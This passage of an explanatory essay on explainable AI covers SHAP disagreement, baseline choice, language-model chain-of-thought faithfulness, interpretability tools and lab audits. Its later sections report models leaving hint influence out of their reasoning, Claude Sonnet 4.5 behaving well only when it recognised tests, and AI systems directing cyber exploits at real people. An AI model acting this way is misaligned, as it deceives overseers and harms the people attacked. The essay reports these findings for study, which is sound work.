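The best evidence that an explanation is true of the network would be a proven limit on how fast the network's slope can change around the inputs being explained. Günther and colleagues add that the person receiving the explanation must know the limit. Another kind of evidence would be a test of whether a trained network's outputs on new, realistic inputs can be predicted better with the explanations than without them.

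Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions revealed how the output responded when one feature changed by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, perhaps because those networks had learned quite simple functions. On images, every method was close to guessing.

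This supports the reply for some methods on some tabular data, but not in general. The test put SHAP at some disadvantage, because SHAP compares an input with a distant baseline and isn't designed to describe small changes. The image results are also hard to interpret because each feature was a single pixel, and people rarely want to know about individual pixels.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) is more encouraging. On 30 series of sales data, the attributions passed both deletion and insertion tests, even when the researchers changed the random sample that SHAP used as its baseline. This is good evidence that the attributions reflected that model's behaviour, though both tests have their usual weaknesses.

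Training can also make networks smoother. Günther and colleagues cite studies in which networks trained to resist small changes to an image had gradients that people found easier to interpret. This fits their theorem, but it is only evidence that the gradients are plausible to people. Someone would still have to test whether those gradients predict the networks' behaviour better.

Without such evidence, people can test the network directly by running it on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a network responds to a watermark of ten pixels, with no false alarms and a more than 90% chance of catching a real dependence. At a thousandth of a second per run, the check would take 20 seconds. But this guarantee requires a known limit on how steeply the output can change, since otherwise the output could take any value between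 the tested inputs.

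## When explanations disagree or change

A refused loan applicant can get different explanations of the same decision in three ways:

- Two methods, such as the gradient and SHAP, give different results for one output.
- One method gives different results when someone changes its settings or its random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.
- The bank trains a new model that is just as accurate and makes the same decision, but the explanation changes.

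### Two baselines, two main reasons

The earlier SHAP calculation compared the applicant at (0.3, 0.5) with a perfect applicant at (1, 1). The bank could instead compare her with an approved customer at (0.6, 0.9).

| | Baseline (1, 1) | Baseline (0.6, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the baseline | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score with only income switched | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Score with only repayment record switched | 0.5 | 0.1 |
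| Applicant's score | 0 | 0 |
| Income's share | (−0.7 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.6 | (−0.3 − 0.1) / 2 = −0.2 |
| Repayment record's share | (−0.5 − 0.3) / 2 = −0.4 | (−0.4 − 0.2) / 2 = −0.3 |

Income is the main reason in the first calculation and repayment record in the second. Both are correct, because each calculation compares the applicant with someone different. The applicant is further behind a perfect applicant on income (0.7 against 0.5), but further behind this customer on repayment record (0.4 against 0.3).

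### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first asked 25 data scientists at American companies what they count as a disagreement. Almost all said that the raw numbers from different methods aren't comparable. They cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down. The researchers turned these answers into six measures:

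| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both explanations |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same position |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same direction |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both with the same position and direction |
| Rank correlation | How well two orderings of chosen features match, from −1 to 1 |
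| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features that come in the same order in both |

They then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, text and images. For a network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative correlation) for several defendants. Sampling error in SHAP can't explain this, because the data have only seven features and the team calculated SHAP exactly. Feature agreement looked better, but this is weak evidence of consistency because any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three.

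On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of explanation methods. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions (a correlation of 0.90), but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

Many of these methods calculate different things, so their results need not agree. For the refused applicant, the gradient is (0, 0) and SHAP gives (−0.6, −0.4), and both are right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends reporting a real disagreement only after checking that both methods explain the same output using the same features, that they treat missing features alike and use the same baseline, and that neither has a large sampling error.

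*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to interactions between features, which methods divide up differently, and to correlations, which only some methods take into account. It looks for regions of the data where explanations agree. In the loan network, one such region is the slope, where the gradient is (1, 1). For an applicant at (0.8, 0.7), multiplying the gradient by the applicant's difference from the baseline (1, 1) gives (−0.2, −0.3), exactly the SHAP values. The same multiplication gives (0, 0) for the refused applicant, because the cut-off at zero makes her two features interact.

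### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose SHAP 67% of the time and the gradient multiplied by the input 7%. Some preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer, and others said SHAP and LIME suit tabular data. About a third of the reasons given were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition. But one participant noticed that an explanation gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data.

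Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, comes from these 14 people.

### The same method, run twice

SHAP programs usually average over many baselines drawn from the training data. Suppose 40% of the bank's records are at (1, 1) and 60% at (0.6, 0.9). Averaged over all of them, the refused applicant's shares are −0.36 for income and −0.34 for repayment record. To save time, the program draws 100 records at random. In about 9% of runs, fewer than a third of these are at (1, 1), and repayment record becomes the main reason.

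In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by running SHAP five times on the same model and the same person, with 100 background records each time. For a transformer network trained on a large credit dataset, two runs gave different top features in 42.9% of comparisons. The figure was 4.4% on a smaller German credit dataset and 5.9% on diabetes data.

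The network gave one German applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but two runs gave entirely different top three reasons. One listed credit amount, existing credits and loan duration, and the other listed savings, checking account and credit history. This applicant was unusual. For the median applicant in the same data, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

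The runs looked almost identical when measured by the overall distance between their SHAP values. But the order of the features changed because many had similar values, so a small shift was enough to swap them. This might not matter to a developer looking at a full chart, but it would matter to a lender who has to name the main reasons for a decision. Drawing more records helps. In the large credit dataset, the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 records and 19% with 1,600.

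### Equally accurate models

A bank can change its explanations by changing the model, even if no decision changes. Suppose it replaces the loan network with a rule that outputs 1 if income and repayment record sum to at least 1.2, and 0 otherwise. Every applicant gets the same decision as before. Starting from the baseline (1, 1), changing either feature alone to the refused applicant's value leaves the output at 1, and changing both makes it 0. SHAP therefore gives each feature −0.5, and income is no longer the main reason for the refusal.

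Retraining the same type of model can also change its explanations. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained identical networks with different seeds or a different order of training examples. They tested how well a simple classifier could tell which network an explanation came from. Their scale runs from 0%, where the classifier was always right, to 100%, where it could only guess. The networks averaged about 33%, compared with 94% for support vector machines, an older type of model. The test is harsh because a classifier can pick up small systematic differences that would not change the reasons a person sees in an explanation.

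Lin and Wang (2025) had a more reassuring result in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*. They trained 100 XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees, on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models predicted defaults about equally well. For each model, the researchers ranked 79 features by their total SHAP values over all accounts. Agreement among the 100 rankings was 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four.

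The middle of the ranking was much less stable. One feature, which recorded whether a customer was using revolving credit in a particular month, took 25 different positions between 15th and 61st. Features that rarely apply also raise the score of 0.98. For example, an eight-month payment delay in April 2005 came last in all 100 models, but only two accounts had one. Most importantly, the rankings cover the whole portfolio, so they don't show whether each model would give an individual customer the same reasons.

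Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks, varying the starting weights, the order of the data or the units randomly switched off during training. They compared attributions for individual predictions only where two networks predicted the same class. Networks with nearly equal accuracy could still rely on different features. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least agreement, while on images the source of randomness mattered less.

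Explanations may differ more between types of model than between seeds. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons, the correlation between SHAP rankings was below 0.5. Rankings mostly matched for models of the same type, but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In a linear model, the SHAP value of income depends only on income, whereas in a tree it can also depend on the repayment record. More data won't remove that difference if the features really do interact.

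Explanations that differ can still be faithful, since each may describe its own model correctly, and a refused applicant needs to know about the model the bank used. The variation matters more to a scientist who treats one network's explanation as evidence about a disease, and to an applicant who follows advice that no longer helps once the model is retrained.

### Choosing the convenient explanation

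In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that the freedom to choose among explanations is dangerous when the giver and receiver of an explanation want different things. A developer looking for a bug wants the most revealing explanation, but a bank that expects a refused applicant to complain would prefer one that is hard to challenge.

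The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data. Bordt and colleagues show how much these choices can change an explanation. In the German credit data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals. A linear model and a random forest trained on diabetes data agreed on 94% of predictions but could give quite different SHAP values for the same person. In an artificial example with two groups, limiting the reference data to the person's own group shifted almost all of the SHAP attribution from one feature to the other.

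The bank doesn't have to lie, unlike a provider that builds a system to deceive auditors. If the bank worries that its use of income will attract complaints, it can choose the baseline (0.6, 0.9) and truthfully tell the applicant that her repayment record was the main reason. She can repeat the calculation and find no mistake.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that no "unique, true reason" exists for the output of a complicated model. That is right if nobody has specified the question. Once someone specifies it by choosing the output to explain, the baseline and how to treat missing features, SHAP has one correct answer, which an auditor can check. The practical danger remains, because whoever makes these choices can largely determine the answer.

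They also argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for a regulator looking for discrimination, but it helps an individual applicant less because she usually can't query the model.

### What the remedies cost

Fixing the method and baseline in advance stops a bank from choosing them case by case. But the bank could still pick a convenient convention at the start, so a regulator or court would have to set the convention or at least demand reasons for it. Shanklin and colleagues examined one American bank's proposed procedure, which uses SHAP with a fixed baseline to choose the reasons given in refusal notices. They found that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open. With a fixed baseline, the bank can also answer only one question, which may not be the applicant's.

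Fixing the random seed takes less computation but achieves less. The bank would get the same answer every time, but another seed might have given a different one. Hwang and colleagues found a similar problem when they replaced random background records with a small set of typical ones. The explanations barely changed between runs, but on the large credit dataset the top three features usually differed from those calculated with all the training data.

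**Averaging** several runs of the same calculation reduces sampling error but takes more computing. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions once, or roughly 10 seconds each, and five runs would take five times as long. Averaging the results of different methods is a mistake because the methods measure different things. For the refused applicant, the average of the gradient and SHAP is (−0.3, −0.2), which doesn't correspond to what either method measures.

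**Reporting uncertainty** is more honest. Hwang and colleagues suggest showing how often each feature ranks in the top three across five runs. For the unusual German applicant, no feature ranked there more than three times. A developer can use these counts, but a lender that must state its principal reasons can't write that they vary. The counts also reflect only the variation between runs, not the effect of the choice of baseline.

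Researchers can also train a network so that explanation methods agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This gives users fewer conflicts to resolve but doesn't make the explanations faithful.

A model that is readable by design, such as Rudin's rule list, removes the need to estimate anything, where such a model exists and is accurate enough. But several readable models can be equally accurate and give different reasons. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to limit this by fixing the list of concepts and the meaning of "absent" before training, though different runs still produce different weights. People also still have to choose which comparison to make. The loan network is as readable as a network can be, but its main reason still depends on the baseline.

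### When disagreement is harmless

Disagreement does no harm if people know that the methods answer different questions, as the gradient and SHAP do for the refused applicant.

Disagreement between explanations also does little harm when someone will test them. If LIME and SHAP point a developer to different suspicious features, the developer can remove each in turn and retrain the network. The second explanation may even provide a useful lead that wasn't in the first.

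Finally, a changed order may not matter if the values are close. The applicant loses nothing when −0.36 and −0.34 swap places in one run out of eleven if the bank shows her both shares and names the comparison. But if its letter has room for only one reason, the order in that run determines whether she spends the next year working on her income or on her repayment record.

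## Explanations of large language models

A large language model, a network trained to continue text, comes close to the plain-language interface that Ras and colleagues wanted for lay users. A refusal letter has room for only a few reasons, but anyone talking to a chatbot can ask why it gave an answer, say they didn't understand, and get a simpler version.

A language model generates an explanation of its answer the same way it generates the rest of its text, by producing words that are likely to follow the words so far. Its training texts contain many examples of people giving sensible reasons, so it can produce sensible reasons for almost any answer, whether or not those reasons influenced the answer. SHAP values, by contrast, come from a fixed calculation that an auditor can repeat.

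### Reasons, reasoning and evidence

Suppose a bank lets a language model decide on loan applications, and a refused applicant wants to know why. The bank could give her any of these:

| What she gets | When the model writes it | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| A reason, such as "your repayment record is too weak" | After the decision | Whether it fits what she knows about her finances |
| The model's written reasoning, also called its chain of thought | Before the decision | Whether the steps lead to the decision |
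| Evidence, such as the line in her file that records a missed payment | With the decision | Whether she really missed that payment |

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong even for a simple sum. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Researchers found that the network uses both features that calculate and something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Its answer explains well how to add the two numbers but leaves out the lookup table.

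Reasoning written before the answer has a better chance of being faithful, because the model can use it to produce the answer, though it doesn't always do so. In one of Barez and colleagues' examples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 to calculate the perimeter without mentioning a correction. The right value must have come from somewhere other than the written steps.

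Researchers can test whether a step in a model's written reasoning affects its answer by deleting or changing that step. If the answer changes, the step mattered, although the reasoning may still omit other influences. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because networks often have several routes to the same answer, and one can take over when another fails. For example, one model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12".

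When a language model cites evidence for refusing someone credit, such as a missed payment, the applicant can check that evidence without trusting the model's account of itself. If the missed payment belongs to someone else, she has grounds to contest the decision. But accurate evidence doesn't show how the model used it. The model may have refused her because of her postcode even if she did miss a payment.

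Whether an explanation reflects how the model actually reached its answer matters more to some users than to others. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training data but explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still use the explanation to check the diagnosis against the patient. Someone who suspects discrimination needs to know what actually influenced the model, which an acceptable-sounding explanation could hide.

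Many researchers treat written reasoning as if it met this stricter need. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medicine, 16 of 42 did so.

### Planting a hint

The usual test of written reasoning resembles the hospital tags that researchers planted in X-rays, because it introduces an influence they already know about:

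1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. If a hint changes 50 answers and appears in the reasoning for 20 of them, the score is 40%.

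Turpin and colleagues ran an early experiment of this type in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They arranged multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains the logic of the experiment. If a question could affect the answer only through the written reasoning, a feature of the question that was missing from the reasoning could not change the answer.

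Newer "reasoning models" learn through trial and error to write long chains of thought before they answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint, and Chua and Evans compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six kinds of hint to test 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 questions, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer.

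| Model | Tested by | Reasoning that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary model) | Chua and Evans | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chua and Evans | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 25% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | Young | 89.9% |

The two results for DeepSeek-R1 are 20 points apart, so the details of the test matter a lot. Even on the same 10,276 cases, Young's overall rates varied by 12.9 points across three scoring methods. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the 50-point gap between the best and worst of the 12 is probably real. A model's training method and family predicted its score better than its size did.

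Disclosure also varied by type of hint, and was lowest for consistency hints, which appeal to an earlier answer (35.5%), and sycophancy hints, which give someone's opinion (53.9%). Young had expected it to be lowest for hints hidden in a question's metadata or in grading code. Lay users often supply sycophancy hints. Someone who asks "This is just a strained muscle, isn't it?" may get a yes partly because of how they phrased the question. When sycophancy hints influenced answers in Young's data, the reasoning didn't mention that influence in nearly half of cases.

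A model may also report some influences much more often than others. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Most people read only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning. In a keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. A more ordinary possibility is that a short answer leaves out most of a long chain of reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

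### Reasoning that the model needs

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that simple hints, such as an answer attributed to a professor, are a poor test of a model's written reasoning, because the model can copy the answer without writing anything down. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, treats written reasoning as a scratchpad rather than a report. People don't need paper to repeat what someone told them, but they may need it for a long calculation, and then the paper will show how they did it.

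To test this, METR gave three models mathematics questions that they had failed ten times out of ten, together with a clue to the answer. A model that then answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from very easy to quite hard. One was an email exchange implying that the answer was four more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta.

METR also measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing out its reasoning. The three types of clue it had copied from Anthropic's tests were all easy enough to work out this way, but others were practically impossible to use without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with these harder clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed how it had worked out the clue nor mentioned using it.

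This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful in the relaxed sense because the model shows every step, even though it invented the dream. Under the strict definition, which requires the model to mention the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even with hard clues. The relaxed definition may be enough for a developer who wants to catch a model cheating, but the invented dream would mislead a refused applicant who needs to know where a claim about her came from.

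METR then had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning and judge whether a clue had been involved. It caught 99.3% of the cases and raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the runs without a clue. If few answers depend on a clue, most of the flags can be false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers depend on a hidden clue. o3 would flag 99 of them along with about 376 others, so only about one flag in five would be right. The flags would still help people decide which answers to examine first.

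One weakness of the experiment is its unusual prompt, which METR wrote to get the models to use clues they usually ignored. The prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. The results still held when METR made modest attempts to get the models to hide their reasoning.

For a refused applicant, the main limitation of METR's findings is that unfair influences can be very simple. A model can treat a name or postcode as a sign of someone's race without using a scratchpad, so the findings give her little assurance that this would appear in its reasoning.

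Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models. He adds that, according to OpenAI, the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's argument still applies to tasks that need written reasoning, but there may be fewer such tasks with each new model.

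### Looking inside the network

Engineers who have a model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They call this mechanistic interpretability, and it was the second most common topic in the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, at 19%. Individual units are often hard to interpret. A well-known unit in one image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network with more concepts than units stores several unrelated concepts in each unit.

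A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts with a second network. In a common version, this network takes the list x of a layer's values and computes a much longer list of features f, from which it then rebuilds the original values as x̂:

f = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term keeps the rebuilt values close to the originals, and the second pushes most features to zero, so only a few are active for any one word. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it, for example "flattery". They can test the name by turning the feature up and checking whether the model's text becomes more flattering. The name is still an interpretation by a person or another model. The rebuilt values are never a perfect copy, so the features leave out some of what the network computes.

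Circuit analysis follows the computation from one feature to the next. Researchers estimate how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to a single output, then draw the strongest connections as a graph. This is how they found the lookup table in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To check a connection, they can switch off a feature and see whether later features change as the graph predicts. Each graph covers only one output, so an engineer who understands how the model adds 36 and 59 still has to find out whether it adds other numbers the same way.

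Researchers now disagree about whether they need the second network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the older image network. He reports that ordinary improvements to the network's design make 99 to 100% of the units in the last layer easy to interpret. He also proposes, as a working hypothesis, that networks are generally readable as they are.

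Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether ordinary units are useful in language models. The units changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained tools did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better at detecting harmful text. If an engineer only needs to detect one known problem and has examples of it, a classifier may therefore be the better tool, even though it explains less.

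### What the laboratories report

Two leading laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models towards solving specific safety problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where his team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that doesn't show up in a model's text and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

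The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest success that Nanda and colleagues describe. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers found a direction in the network's activations that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The 0% was clearly misleading, but the true rate may also differ from 8% because the correction was only partial.

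*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives engineers text instead of numbers. One language model turns a layer's values into a description, and another tries to recover the values from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out important information tends to score badly.

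During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not say so in its output. But this tool also produces fluent text, and its training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment.

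The tools have also missed serious problems. Lindsey says that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems. Anthropic investigated such incidents in 2026 and could not identify a single root cause. It acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and has since added tests for these behaviours.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own models, and they choose which cases to publish, so the failures they admit are more convincing. The successes are still useful evidence that these tools can help experts investigate a specific suspicion, but they don't show that a model is safe if an audit finds nothing. A bank's customer can't use the tools, which require access to the network's internal values.

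### Checking explanations by the thousand

Developers who offer written explanations to the public have to judge far more text than they can read. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) reports how nine practitioners said they deal with this. Five were research scientists at large technology companies, two were doctoral students and two were professors. Three had never had to evaluate explanations directly, so they drew on similar work, such as judging translations or summaries.

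All nine said that automatic scores, often from another AI model, were becoming a popular way to measure quality. The industry researchers used them almost by default because they had to work quickly and could rarely pay people to rate the texts. The academics were more willing to collect human ratings. One professor's team typically collects them for a small part of the data and compares them with the automatic scores.

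The practitioners had no single definition of a good explanation, although five named factual accuracy as a useful measure. They found the scores hard to interpret. "The most important issue is making sense of the score," said one, who wanted the system to explain how it had reached the score. Another trusted a score if it agreed with their own judgment. That is a reasonable check on facts they can see, but it favours plausible explanations, as does asking an expert whether a heatmap looks right.

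Nobody can read a million explanations, so practitioners look at samples, which one of them called "not very satisfactory". Several wanted to see how the scores were distributed before choosing examples to read. Hossain and colleagues built a tool that does this for models that answer questions about images. It shows three scores for each explanation:

- Visual fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that another model confirms. If it confirms four out of five, the score is 0.8.
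- Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer rather than the others. If a model rates the support for four possible answers at 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first was chosen, the score is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6.
- Concept attribution is the share of the relevant things in the image that the explanation mentions.

In a test, 16 researchers and practitioners identified more potential problems using this tool than using a spreadsheet-like display, although some preferred the simpler display for examining one case closely. An explanation could get the maximum on all three scores and still be unfaithful, because the scores compare its text with the image, the question and the possible answers, but not with the computation that produced the answer.
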